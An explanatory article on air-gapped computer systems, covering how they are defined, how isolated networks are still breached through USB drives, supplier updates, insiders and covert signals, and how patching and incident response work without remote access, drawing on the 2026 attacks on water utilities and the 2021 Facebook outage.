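# Air-gapped computer systems: protection from intrusion and the ability to recover or intervene from outside

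## What an air gap is and what it cuts off

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and the outside, so data crosses only when a person carries it. Armed forces use air gaps to protect classified computers, and industrial firms use them for machinery that could injure people if it malfunctioned. Developers of advanced AI now have to decide whether to use them for the files that make up a trained model and for the machines that run it.

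A network is a set of computers that exchange data over cables or radio. If it has a path to the internet, an attacker anywhere in the world can send traffic towards it. A system's attack surface is all the places where an attacker can try to get in or get something out. An attacker may use these places to plant malware, which is software written to act against the interests of the system's owner, or to exfiltrate data, which means taking it without permission. Removing the network connection removes much of the attack surface, but also the path a remote engineer would have used to notice a fault, send a correction or shut the system down.

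That loss matters a great deal in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switchgear, because a fault may need a response before anyone can drive to the site. NIST, the US standards institute, says these systems detect or cause a direct change in the physical world and are found in every kind of critical infrastructure.

### The standard definition

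Several official definitions of an air gap come from *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), which describes it as an interface between two systems at which "they are not connected physically" and "any logical connection is not automated". The second condition means that data moves only by hand, under human control. In Shirey's example, a person transfers data between two computers on opposite sides of a room by carrying a disk from one to the other. The Committee on National Security Systems, a US government body, adopted the wording in its 2015 glossary. NIST's *Glossary*, which gathers terms from that document and others, carries a warning that readers should not treat most of its entries as official or preferred.

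Under this definition, an air gap is a property of a pair of systems. A plant's control network can have an air gap between it and the internet but none between it and the office next door, so calling a machine "air-gapped" is not very informative without specifying what it is separated from. The definition also allows data to move between the two systems, for example on a disk carried across the room.

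Other bodies define the isolated system instead, and have found it hard. The CA/Browser Forum is where browser makers and the companies that issue website certificates agree on security rules. One of its proposals (CA/Browser Forum, 2021) began with a circular description of an air-gapped system as one "kept offline or otherwise air-gapped", then went on to physical and logical separation. The Forum's *Network and Certificate System Security Requirements* (2025) define it more clearly as "Physically and logically separated, disconnected, and isolated from all other Systems." Taken literally, this is too strict to be practical, because the same document counts any equipment that stores data as a system, which would include a USB drive.

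The 2007 wording handles radio poorly, since two laptops on the same Wi-Fi have no cable between them. One amendment discussed at the forum in 2022 would have added the words "or wirelessly". *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) was a reply to that proposal. US bank regulators go further with a definition, reproduced in the glossary *Appendix C*, that calls for isolation "physically, electrically, and electromagnetically".

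The term also has a second official sense, which is easy to confuse with the first. In NIST's entry on the *logical perimeter*, from the same 2015 glossary, the air gap is the place where an appropriate authority reliably reviews a system's output before it reaches people outside. A courier who carries out an unchecked disc keeps the air gap intact in Shirey's sense but bypasses it in this one.

### The plumbing device behind the name

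Plumbers used air gaps long before computer engineers did. In plumbing, an air gap is the open vertical space between the end of a supply pipe and the rim of the basin below it. If the pressure in the mains drops, suction can pull liquid backwards up a pipe, and the gap ensures that the pipe draws in air instead of dirty water. The National Drinking Water Clearinghouse, a US information programme, ranks the air gap among the most effective protections against backflow and gives its usual size as twice the diameter of the supply pipe or one inch, whichever is greater.

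The drawbacks of air gaps in plumbing carry over fairly well to computers. Water loses its pressure when it falls through open air, so each gap in a continuous piping system adds the expense of a reservoir and a second set of pumps (Water Quality Association, 2022). The protection is also easy to undo, since a hose running from the tap into a full sink eliminates the gap. The City of Carmel tells its residents that an air gap generally gives maximum protection, but that a bypass destroys the effect entirely.

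The comparison with plumbing is misleading in one respect. A plumbing air gap lets water through in one direction without anyone's help, so it is closer to a data diode (hardware that lets data cross a boundary in only one direction) than to an air gap between computers.

### Four flows across the boundary

The boundary is the line between the isolated system and everything else, and it takes in every person and object that crosses. Four kinds of thing can flow over it:

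- data in, such as files and software updates;
- data out, such as documents, designs and stored records;
- commands in, the instructions that make the system do something now;
- observation out, the readings and alarms from which people outside learn what state the system is in.

The New Hampshire Department of Information Technology's *Cybersecurity Glossary* reprints the US government's definition of "access", which similarly covers communicating with a system, using its resources, gaining knowledge of what it holds, and controlling its components. The flows can overlap. For example, Shirey defines "active content" as software bound to a document that runs by itself when a user opens the file, so the document enters as data and then works as a command.

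To see why the flows matter, suppose a water company has a pumping-station controller that starts a pump when the level in a tank falls and stops it when the tank is full. The manufacturer's engineer who understands the controller and an attacker who wants to cut off the town's water are both several hours away.

| Flow | The repairer's use of it | The attacker's use of it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation out | Reads tank levels and error codes, and sees that the pump starts too late | Reads the same levels, and learns when the tank is nearly empty |
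| Data out | Copies the settings and logs to study them | Copies the settings and logs to plan the attack |
| Data in | Sends corrected software | Sends malware |
| Commands in | Stops the pump before it overheats | Stops the pump while the tank drains |

Each row is a single path with two possible users. The users differ in authorisation, which passwords, checks and people have to establish. Removing a cable takes the path away from both. It does not prevent what Shirey calls an inside attack, in which somebody misuses legitimate access, because that person is already inside the boundary.

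Attackers and repairers also both need to interact with a system repeatedly. The Committee on National Security Systems describes the advanced persistent threat, its term for a skilled and well-funded adversary, as determined to maintain the "level of interaction" that its objectives require. An engineer diagnosing an odd fault reads a value, changes a setting and reads the value again. Behind an air gap, each round requires a trip to the machine or a phone call to someone standing at it.

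The four flows still happen, but they are slower and depend on who is in the building. People carry data in and out on removable media, such as USB drives and discs. Someone has to type commands at the keyboard and read the screen to see what the system is doing.

### Neighbouring terms

A firewall is a device or program on a live connection that passes or blocks traffic according to rules. Any of the four flows can run if the rules allow it, and a mistake in the rules can let through more than the owner intended.

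Network segmentation divides a network into parts so that an intruder in one part cannot easily move to the next. The parts usually stay connected through controlled points, which can still allow people outside to help. 24x7 Magazine, reporting on a US federal guide for operational technology, describes segmentation as a primary defence alongside remote access through dedicated, hardened machines. Segmentation becomes an air gap only when the parts share no connection at all.

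A sandbox uses software to limit what a running program can reach. The computer it runs on may itself be online. The separation holds only while the sandbox software is configured correctly and has no flaw the program can exploit.

"Logical air gap" is largely a vendors' term for separation by access rights, encryption or software settings on equipment that still has a physical connection. Such separation does not meet Shirey's first condition for an air gap. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists physical, logical and cloud versions, and concedes that the last two are easier to keep up to date but less secure.

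Some vendors distinguish air-gapped networks from isolated ones. Mattermost's *What Is an Air-Gapped Network?* uses "isolated network" for one that typically still has a restricted gateway, such as a firewall that lets selected traffic out.

### Hard cases

A computer is not air-gapped if only a software setting keeps it off the internet. Its cable is still plugged in, or its wireless adapter is still installed. None of the four flows runs over the network while the setting holds, but any program with enough privileges can restore all four, including malware that came in on a USB drive. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes an air-gapped computer as incapable of connecting, and this one can connect. Josefowitz proposes that nobody should be able to overcome the separation without physical manipulation that leaves evidence, such as a cable where none belongs or a switch in an unexpected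 position. The computer fails this test too, because changing a setting leaves no such evidence.

A wireless adapter may receive data even when it has not joined a network. If its driver is active, it can process the signals that nearby access points broadcast, and a flaw in its firmware could let an attacker use those signals to break in.

Virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical computer) are less isolated. PKI Solutions' *Offline Certificate Authority* points out that even if a virtual machine has no network connection, an administrator can get into it remotely through the networked computer that hosts it. All four flows therefore remain, both for the administrator and for anyone who steals the administrator's password.

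A machine that somebody connects for one hour a week is offline for the other 167. During the connected hour all four flows run at full speed, and software seldom needs that long. Malware already on the machine can collect files all week, then send them out and fetch new instructions within two minutes of connecting. The schedule hinders repairers more than attackers like this, since a fault that occurs at a random moment waits three and a half days on average for the next window. The schedule does prevent attacks that somebody has to steer from moment to moment, and it shortens the time in which a stranger can find the machine. Some backup systems connect this way for that reason.

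Plumbing inspectors would still reject a cable that is plugged in once a week, because their standards would count it as a connection even while it is unplugged. They call a link between drinking water and anything else a cross-connection. The USC Foundation for Cross-Connection Control and Hydraulic Research includes removable sections and temporary devices if backflow can occur through them, and EPA's *Cross-Connection Control Manual* (2003) counts potential connections along with actual ones.

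A plant may have an air gap on every drawing and still have a forgotten modem in a cabinet, left there years ago by a supplier who serviced a turbine over the telephone line. All four flows remain, quite possibly with full control of the equipment, because the modem was meant for remote maintenance. The Committee on National Security Systems calls an undocumented way into a computer system a backdoor.

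A modem that the plant's own engineers don't know about is the worst of these cases, because an outsider who finds its number can use the connection, while the engineers can neither call in through it nor monitor it. Trout's *Air-gapped Network* bans cellular modems and any wired, wireless or cellular path to the outside. Such a ban is only as effective as the search for forbidden connections, which requires someone to open the cabinets and look.

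Whether a private network that joins several sites by encrypted link counts as air-gapped depends on where the boundary lies. In a 2017 CA/Browser Forum discussion, a contributor who signed as Tim suggested that an organisation should identify a security perimeter, then call a system air-gapped if it has no physical connection to anything outside that perimeter and nobody can reach it from there. The perimeter can enclose several buildings, and all four flows run automatically between them, as on any network.

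How isolated the sites are from the outside depends on the link between them. If they share a dedicated cable that joins no other network, none of the four flows crosses the boundary by design, though somebody who taps the cable can still see when the sites exchange data and how much. If the link is an encrypted tunnel through the public internet, Shirey's first condition fails. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the traffic or altering it unnoticed, but the devices at each end have to accept packets from the internet, and a flaw in one of them could open all four flows at once. The CA/Browser Forum accordingly lists virtual private networks, the usual name for such tunnels, among the software tools for segmentation, and requires physically separate networks for the systems that hold its members' most important keys.

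On either kind of line, malware that enters at one site can spread to the others, and an engineer at one site can repair systems at all of them. AI laboratories whose models need more than one data centre would have to accept the risk of spread along with the ability to make repairs remotely.

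## How much protection isolation gives, and how isolated systems are still breached

An attacker working over a network needs a live connection to break into a system, and then to send commands to the malware planted there and collect what it finds. An air gap removes that connection, so nobody can probe the system remotely for weaknesses, and malware that gets in by another route can only run the instructions it arrived with until someone carries in new ones.

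An air gap does not detect or remove malware, and it does not protect against people who are allowed in the building. If an owner disconnects a machine that is already infected, the attacker can no longer control it remotely, but the malware keeps running.

### Water systems on the open internet

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers struck the operational technology of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Four cities described the effects, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). Braham's treatment plant went offline, and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible until treatment resumed. Plymouth had trouble with cellular communications at two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, and operated them manually. South St. Paul and Maple Plain maintained service after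 the attack affected automated controls, though Maple Plain declared a local state of emergency. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) reported that no city had asked residents to change how they used drinking water, which seems to conflict with Braham's request. The state's IT agency had said more narrowly on 28 July that it knew of no active request of that kind.

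The agency withheld technical details while it investigated, but federal agencies described a wider wave of attacks at the same time. According to FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), water utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. A programmable logic controller is a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as pumps and valves. The attackers found controllers reachable from the internet, changed their network addresses, then turned on password protection with their own passwords. Operators could no longer see what the equipment was doing, and in some cases could not control it. Some utilities had flooding, and some lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, added that the attacks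 had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

The attackers shut the owners out through a path that existed for the owners' convenience, and they could do it to many systems at once. CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems among the July targets, commonly with a controller connected directly to a cellular modem, as Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* reported. The FBI and EPA noted that suppliers had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so a method that worked on one customer could work on the next. If those utilities had been air-gapped, the attackers would have needed a separate visit or infected USB drive for each one, and it seems very unlikely that anyone would do that for a hundred small water systems in a month.

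Officials had not named the attacker when they confirmed the Minnesota incidents. Security researchers suspected a group linked to Iran, partly because the FBI (2026) and other US agencies had updated a warning about Iranian-affiliated attackers on 22 July, four days before the attacks began. As The Hacker News described the campaign covered by that warning, attackers used all four flows across the boundary. They copied out the files that hold a controller's program and settings, put altered versions back, changed the readings on operators' screens, and disabled the logic that sounds alarms and shuts equipment down.

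CISA told utilities to take controllers off the internet "as soon as possible" and to route any remote access they still needed through a gateway or an encrypted link, so the official advice did not require an air gap for everyone. CISA repeated this advice in August, according to Security Affairs' *CISA Warns Water Utilities*. The FBI and EPA also recommended turning the key switch on a controller to its "run" position, which blocks changes to the program until someone turns it back. They warned operators to review the program first, because the switch locks in whatever the controller already holds. At least one organisation had already found altered programs at several of its sites.

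In guidance published on 28 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), with American, British and Canadian partners, called physical isolation "the most effective form of protection" for vital systems. It told operators to build the ability to cut those systems off completely and keep them running, but conceded that this may not be feasible where an operator's sites are far apart or the service depends on the internet.

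The July attacks are good evidence for taking controllers off the open internet. They are little evidence about whether an air gap protects better than a well-run gateway, because many of the victims apparently had neither. If an attacker can turn on password protection, it was off before, and a decent password might have been enough to stop this particular attack.

### What still crosses

Once the network connection has gone, an attacker has to use something or somebody that crosses the boundary for another reason.

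Removable media are the most obvious route into an isolated system, and isolation makes people use them more, because staff who used to send files over the network now carry them on USB drives. The Australian Signals Directorate lists infected media among the risks that isolation brings. Many sites check incoming drives on a dedicated scanning machine, a practice known as sheep dipping. The Directorate points out that this machine may also miss its updates once the site is cut off, and then it will not recognise recent malware.

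Software updates are dangerous because staff deliberately bring them into the isolated system. The supplier's own computers are online, so an attacker can tamper with an update there, and the customer's engineers will then carry the file across and install it with full privileges. Checking the supplier's digital signature catches a file that was altered on the way, but not one that the attacker altered before the supplier signed it.

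An air gap does not protect information about the isolated system that a supplier keeps on its own computers. Micro-Comm, a small Kansas company that makes controllers for water utilities, discovered a breach on 31 July 2026. A criminal group posted what it said were nearly 850,000 of the company's files, according to CNA's *Hack of water sector supplier draws FBI scrutiny*, and a list of the files referred to named government customers and product diagrams. The company said the files contained no customer passwords and that the breach had nothing to do with the attacks on water systems. A researcher at the security firm SentinelOne agreed that the leak did not mean anyone had broken into a water system, but thought it could help attackers in the long run.

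A visiting engineer's laptop is harder to check than a USB drive. It is a complete computer, it was probably on the internet the day before, and it joins the isolated network as soon as the engineer plugs it in. If its wireless adapter is on at the same time, there is no air gap during the visit. Some sites avoid this problem by keeping their own laptops for visitors to use, but they then have to keep another set of machines up to date.

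An insider with legitimate access can directly copy files, change settings or bring in a drive. An outside attacker may bribe, threaten or deceive an insider into doing this. Isolation probably makes this route more attractive because it blocks easier ones.

Isolated systems may also have connections that nobody has recorded. CISA warned that the July attackers were targeting cellular modems installed by operators, vendors or installers, which might not appear in a utility's records or routine scans. It told even utilities with mature security to check for them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing an isolated network throughout the period of isolation by trying to connect in both directions between it and the networks around it, with an alert to staff if any attempt succeeds. These tests can find a link between two networks the operator knows about, but they can miss a modem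 that dials out to a third.

### Malware built for isolated networks

The known breaches of air gaps are few, and USB drives run through nearly all of them.

Agent.btz, a worm (malware that copies itself from machine to machine), spread through US military networks in 2008. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defence, wrote two years later that it started from an infected flash drive in a laptop at a base in the Middle East and spread undetected on both classified and unclassified systems. He described the result as a beachhead from which data could travel to servers under foreign control.

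Someone carried Stuxnet into Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz on removable media, and it attacked the industrial control systems there and did physical damage. It was on a computer at the plant in 2009, and a Belarusian antivirus company discovered it on 17 June 2010, so it may have operated for about a year before outsiders knew it existed. Its development probably began in 2005 or earlier. Analysts generally credit it with substantial damage to the Iranian nuclear programme. Its developers could not rely on controlling it once it was inside, so they had to build the plan of attack into the program, which required detailed knowledge of the target beforehand. This requirement is a large part of the difficulty that an air gap creates for an attacker.

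Espionage is harder than sabotage in that the stolen data has to come back out. ESET (2021), a Slovak security company, compared every publicly known malware framework (a set of malicious programs that work together) for air-gapped networks. It found 17 over 15 years, four of which came to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 served some form of espionage and used USB drives to move data in and out. SecurityWeek reported that all of them target only Windows.

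Attackers can use USB drives to carry commands to an isolated machine and bring data back. They first break into an internet-connected computer in the same organisation, often by email. When someone plugs a USB drive into that computer, the malware copies itself on to the drive. An employee then takes the drive to an isolated machine, where the malware runs, collects documents and hides them on the drive. When the employee next plugs the drive into the connected computer, the malware sends the documents to the attackers and picks up new commands for the isolated machine. If the drive makes one round trip a week, the attackers can send commands and receive the results only once a week.

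ESET's researchers call frameworks of this sort "connected". They also found "offline" frameworks, which use no internet-connected computer as an intermediary and rely on a person at the site to bring the drive and take it away. Because connected frameworks go through a computer outside the air gap, ESET's first recommendation is to keep email off connected computers or open it only in a separate virtual environment. It also recommends disabling USB ports where possible, cleaning drives before use, preventing programs from running directly off them, and examining the isolated machines regularly.

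Some of the uniformity in these findings comes from how ESET chose the cases. *Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022) defines the malware it covers as implementing an offline, covert means of communication between an isolated system and the attacker. This definition favors espionage, since it excludes malware that arrives on a USB drive and damages equipment without communicating with the attacker. The count also includes only malware that was found and publicly reported. Isolated machines often lack the up-to-date security software that finds malware elsewhere, and their owners tend not to disclose breaches.

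Researchers may discover a framework without fully understanding how it works. Ramsay, one of the frameworks found in 2020, gathered Word, PDF and ZIP files in a hidden folder and attached copies of itself to programs on removable drives. ESET could not establish how its operators retrieved the files from isolated machines, according to an account that the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced on his blog. The samples may be missing a component, or some of the files may never have got out.

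The espionage group GoldenJackal used tools of the same kind, which also reached isolated machines through USB drives. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) reports that the group used one set against a South Asian embassy in Belarus from at least August 2019, and a later, more modular set against a government organisation in a European Union country on various occasions between May 2022 and March 2024. The group first came to public notice in May 2023, according to The Hacker News' *GoldenJackal Target Embassies and Air-Gapped Systems Using Malware Toolsets* (2024). By then it had been operating for almost four years, and it continued to attack the European organisation for another ten months. ESET believes the aim was to steal confidential information, but how much the group took is not public. It is also unclear who runs the group.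 SecurityWeek's *Cyberspies Target Air-Gapped Systems at European Government Organization* mentions only small overlaps with Turla, a group linked to Russia.

The figures of 17 frameworks in 15 years and more than 100 water systems in a month can't show how much safer air gaps are, because the first counts types of malware, the second counts targets, and nobody knows how many air-gapped networks there are. The two cases do differ in who can carry out the attack. ESET associates the frameworks with groups that states sponsor or run, while anyone can get into a controller that has a public address and no password. An air gap keeps out attackers who lack the money, patience or interest to get malware carried in, and it delays those who have all three and makes them work slowly.

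### Signals that leak

Computers give off sound, light, heat and radio waves whether or not they have a network connection. Researchers have repeatedly shown that malware can vary these emissions to send data to a nearby receiver. Such a path is usually called a covert channel.

The table compares three well-known demonstrations. One sends data between laptops using near-inaudible sound. The other two, AirHopper and BitWhisper, come from researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, who have produced a good part of this literature. Each sending time is the amount of data divided by the reported rate.

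| Demonstration | Data rate | Distance | Time to send a 256-bit encryption key | Time to send 10 megabytes of documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound between laptops (2013) | About 20 bits per second | About 20 metres | 13 seconds | 46 days |
| AirHopper: radio waves to a mobile phone (2014) | 13 to 60 bytes per second | Up to 7 metres | Under 3 seconds | 2 to 9 days |
| BitWhisper: heat between neighbouring computers (2015) | 1 to 8 bits per hour | Up to 40 centimetres | 32 hours to 11 days | Over 1,000 years |

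These channels are far too slow for a large archive, but an encryption key or a password is tiny, and stealing one may let an attacker read much other material. Owners whose secrets are short therefore have more reason to worry than those protecting large collections of documents.

All three channels need malware on the isolated machine, so they help only an attacker who has already breached it by other means. They also need a receiver nearby, and for the sound channel the receiving laptop must be infected too. Infected machines can relay a message, but this helps the attacker only if the chain ends at a computer with an ordinary network connection. Keeping phones out of the room and moving connected computers away from isolated ones removes many possible receivers.

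Eavesdropping on a screen is an exception because it requires no malware. In 1985, the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck published work on reconstructing a display's picture from its radio emissions, with nothing planted in the computer. The eavesdropper sees only what is on the screen and cannot control the computer. Military sites shield rooms and equipment against this.

In contrast to the laboratory demonstrations, none of the 17 real-world attack frameworks in ESET's study depended on sound, light, heat or radio to cross the gap, probably because USB drives are more practical. A USB drive holds gigabytes, can be carried any distance, and will often have brought the malware in. An attacker with a working drive has little use for a channel that takes a month and a half to send a folder of documents.

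Still, investigators find malware by examining disks, and a sound or flicker used to send data leaves no trace on a disk. If a state had used such a signal to steal a few cryptographic keys from a well-guarded site, the public might well not know. The evidence supports dealing with USB drives first at almost every site, but it is weaker support for ignoring leaked signals at a site where a few hundred bits would be valuable enough for spies to put a team with a receiver in the next building.

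### Counting crossings instead of connections

*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026), a preprint on containing systems whose connections change over time, argues that defenders should verify an air gap by counting every channel by which media ever cross it. An inspector who follows the cables and finds that none leads outside has counted only the connections that are live at that moment.

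Let *A* be the number of links that are always live, *R* the number of channels that open only during a transfer, and *T* the length of the cycle from one transfer to the next. For a true air gap, *A* is zero. Suppose a plant allows inbound transfers during one hour a week, so *T* is 168 hours. If five channels open in that hour (the operators' USB drives, the supplier's update disc, a contractor's laptop, an auditor's drive and the memory cards in spare parts), *R* is five.

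If data crosses the air gap once a week, an inspector who watches for one random hour has a 99.4 per cent chance of seeing no transfer. The inspector's report of zero connections would be accurate, even though five channels need guarding. Someone who watches for *w* hours has a *w*/*T* chance of seeing a transfer, where *T* is the number of hours between transfers, so even a full eight-hour shift gives a chance of less than 5 per cent.

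Even that assumes the transfers follow a schedule. If an adversary can wait until the inspector has gone, as an insider with a USB drive can, then watching for only part of the cycle gives no protection, however long that part is.

A defender who knows when transfers happen needs much less effort on average. The plant can examine five items in one hour and nothing in the other 167, for an average effort of *R*/*T*, or about 0.03 items an hour. Takashita observes that isolated facilities already do this when they inspect media at the door, and that they have an advantage over defenders of ordinary networks because they decide when media cross. The scan has to happen before anyone opens the drive on the isolated machine, because scanning it afterwards takes as much effort and gives no protection.

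The arithmetic is simple, and Takashita presents it as a derivation with no new measurement. In practice, it means an audit should require the owner to list everything that has crossed the gap in the past year, with a named person responsible for checking each kind, rather than certify that no cable leads outside. A missing entry is itself a fault. The undocumented modem and the leaked signals belong on the list because both are channels whether or not the owner has declared them.

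A list of crossings shows where a breach could happen, but counting them doesn't show how likely one is. A count gives the same weight to a contractor's laptop and a blank disc, although the laptop is far more likely to carry malware. It also treats a channel that carries eight bits an hour the same as one that carries gigabytes.

Stuxnet also fits the argument less well than Takashita suggests. In Takashita's account, the defenders were right that nothing was connected, but they were not watching when something crossed the gap. Even if a guard at Natanz had scanned the infected drive in 2009, the scan would very likely have found nothing wrong, because Stuxnet exploited a Windows flaw that was not publicly known until 2010 and that Microsoft did not issue a fix for until August of that year. Scanning drives works against malware that the scanner can recognise, and well-funded attackers try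 to avoid using such malware.

The remaining option is to have fewer crossings. If the plant in the example opened its door every four weeks instead of every week, it would have a quarter as many items to inspect, and an attacker would have a quarter as many chances. But known flaws in its software would go unpatched for up to four weeks.

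## Maintaining and repairing a system that outsiders cannot reach

A patch is a correction that a supplier issues for faulty software. On an air-gapped system, a patch has to wait for the next transfer, and then staff have to test it and find a time to install it. A computer connected to the internet may complete this whole process automatically overnight.

### One patch, from release to installation

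Suppose the supplier of a plant's pump controllers discovers a security flaw and releases a patch. An engineer reads the notice and downloads the patch on an office computer connected to the internet. The engineer checks the supplier's digital signature, a code that stops matching if anyone alters the file, and scans the file for malware. The engineer then copies the file to a disc, carries it in and checks the signature again on the isolated side.

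The plant then tries the patch on a spare controller, because the supplier can't have tested it with every customer's mix of equipment and nobody outside will be able to undo it if it goes wrong. Sometimes a patch depends on an earlier update that the plant skipped. A connected machine would download the missing file in seconds, but here the engineer has to go back to the office computer and start again.

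The last step is to install the patch and restart the controller, which usually means stopping the pump. Plants don't do this often. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how advanced AI changes the risks to infrastructure, lists continuous operation, old equipment and limited testing windows among the constraints on operators.

*Air-gapped systems*, an article by the Norwegian assurance company DNV, says that isolated systems generally receive patches more slowly, but gives no figures. The delay depends largely on the plant's maintenance schedule. If a plant stops its pumps for maintenance every twelve weeks and needs one week to test patches, it should bring them in a week before each stop. A patch released just before that day waits one week to be installed, and one released just after it waits thirteen, so the average wait is seven weeks.

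More frequent transfers would not shorten this average, because the patches would wait inside until the next stop. A plant like this can reduce routine patch transfers to one per stop without slowing its patching, if it has a procedure for bringing in an urgent fix and stopping the pumps early.

A seven-week patching delay would be reckless for a computer on the open internet. It is less serious behind an air gap, since an attacker must first get malware carried in. But DNV warns that operators of isolated systems tend to trust everything inside and have weaker internal controls, such as passwords and monitoring. Malware that gets in may therefore be able to exploit old flaws with little to stop it. Thapa and colleagues expect AI to make attacks cheaper and leave defenders less time to respond, which would make a fixed delay of several weeks more dangerous.

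### Expiry dates, staff and the transfer desk

Antivirus programs and intrusion detectors behind an air gap also get their descriptions of known malware late, as DNV notes. Staff can still read a security warning in the office and act on it the same day, for example by banning a particular type of drive.

Certificates, the electronic documents that machines use to prove their identity to each other, also expire. Software on a connected network can renew them automatically, but an isolated network needs its own authority to issue them or a person to carry in replacements. If nobody replaces them in time, machines may suddenly reject each other's connections, even though nothing has broken and nobody has attacked.

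A computer's clock drifts without a time signal, and if it drifts far enough, the computer will treat a valid certificate as expired. Some software licences also lapse unless the program contacts its supplier. All these failures can be avoided if somebody keeps a list of the dates, but they tend to occur years after the person who installed the system has left.

An isolated system needs more staff on site. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post around the clock takes a little over four people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for holidays and sickness. A plant that keeps a network engineer, a controls engineer and a malware specialist on site at all times needs about fifteen people, and most of them will have little to do on most nights. A supplier's remote support desk can serve hundreds of customers with the same three specialists on duty.

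A modem costs much less than fifteen salaries, so owners are tempted to add a remote connection and still call the system air-gapped. DNV goes too far when it claims that no modern system is truly air-gapped. Its reason is that there is usually some tool for remote management, but it offers no survey to support the claim.

Patches, malware definitions, certificates and licence files often all come in through a transfer desk, where staff check incoming media. Malware that infects the desk's scanning machine could copy itself onto every drive that passes through. Staff can reduce this risk by rebuilding the scanning machine from a clean copy before each session. They can also bring files in on write-once discs, which malware inside the system cannot use to carry data out, and use separate drives for incoming and outgoing files.

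### Responding to an intrusion from inside

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's current guidance on dealing with attacks. It replaced a 2012 edition, written when organisations usually finished responding to an incident within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and it increasingly depends on people outside the organisation, who "may be spread around the world". An air gap keeps those people from using the system directly at any stage.

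The work starts with detection. Nelson and colleagues recommend monitoring networks, computers, staff activity and the building at all times, and constantly sending log records to a few central servers, where software picks out the events that a person should look at. Many organisations pay an outside company to do this monitoring remotely. Such a company may notice an attack sooner than its customers could, because it can compare events across all its customers.

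An air-gapped site needs its own log servers, monitoring software and staff to read the alerts. DNV points out that sending monitoring data to an outside system weakens the air gap, although one-way hardware can reduce the risk. The inside team sees only one site, so it cannot tell whether a suspicious login also appeared at other plants. However, traffic on a control network tends to be much the same every day, which makes a new connection easier to spot. The team should also read the door records alongside the computer logs, since an intrusion into an isolated system often arrives on a device that someone carried in. Nelson and colleagues recommend recording the movement of people and equipment in and out of secure areas at any site.

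The team then has to work out the order of events, the flaw the intruder used, and how far the intrusion has spread. On a connected system, outside specialists log in, copy the relevant records and search the other machines for the same signs, often within the hour. For an isolated system, either a specialist travels to the site or someone carries the records out. The records may contain the information the air gap was meant to protect, and the drive that carries them may also carry the malware. Staff need to document who handled the records and keep the originals unaltered, because Nelson and colleagues treat this data as evidence even when nobody expects a prosecution.

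Containment means stopping the incident from spreading. Nelson and colleagues suggest letting security software quarantine malware automatically, and authorising internet and cloud providers to block some attacks on the customer's behalf. An air gap already provides some containment, because the intruder cannot control the malware over a network. The malware can still spread between machines inside, and stopping it may require someone to unplug cables at night. Nelson and colleagues say that an organisation's policy should state who has the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment. On an isolated site, somebody on every shift needs that authority.

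The site will probably also ban removable media immediately to stop stolen data from leaving and new commands from arriving. But the ban also keeps out the tools needed to investigate and remove the malware. A sensible plan allows one controlled exception, such as a sealed set of discs the site prepared in advance.

An outside team removing malware would normally use a central console to find every affected machine, then delete the malicious files, disable the stolen accounts and install the missing patches on all of them at once. An isolated site can do the same if it has its own console. If not, staff have to visit the machines one by one. They also have to clean the transfer drives and any office computers those drives have been plugged into, or the infection will come back with the next transfer. Nelson and colleagues say that after an intrusion by a very skilled attacker, it may be necessary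 to replace the hardware of every compromised system. A site without spare machines would have to wait for a delivery.

Restoring service on a connected system often means downloading fresh software and copying data back from a remote backup while the supplier's engineers watch. An isolated site needs installation files, licence keys, passwords and a clean copy of its data on the premises. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of compromise before using them, restoring essential services in the right order, and monitoring the system afterwards. The local team has to make all these judgements, possibly for the first time.

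Finally, organisations should learn from the incident, and Nelson and colleagues say they should often share lessons as soon as they identify them. Suppliers of connected products can learn a good deal from the error reports that customers' machines send automatically. An isolated site sends no such reports, so the supplier hears of a fault only if someone writes it up and the owner agrees to release the information. Owners of secret systems have good reasons to refuse, but if they do, another plant with the same equipment may have the same fault.

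Outside service providers are also a risk. Nelson and colleagues note that these providers often have privileged access to their customers' systems, and that an organisation should plan for a dishonest employee at the provider or a break-in there. An isolated site avoids this risk, but its own staff have to do the provider's work.

### Three outages in which remote access failed

Three large outages give some idea of how long repairs take when engineers lose remote access. All three involved systems that were built for remote management and lost it by accident, not air-gapped systems.

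On 4 October 2021, Facebook cut off its own data centres. During routine maintenance, according to Facebook (2021), a command meant to assess capacity on the backbone, the network that joins the data centres, took down every connection on it. A bug in a checking tool had let the command through. Facebook's name servers, which tell other computers where on the internet to find its sites, could no longer reach the data centres and so stopped announcing their own location. Communications of the ACM reported that Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went down worldwide. The outage lasted about six hours, according to Richard (2022), an engineer at Facebook's parent company Meta, in the conference talk *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*.

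Facebook's engineers could not connect in the normal way. Their out-of-band management, a separate path for controlling machines when the ordinary network fails, was down too. Many of their tools for investigating outages also depended on the name servers. Facebook sent people to the data centres, but its own security made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even on site. Communications of the ACM cites news reports that engineers could not get in at all, whereas Facebook says only that it took extra time.

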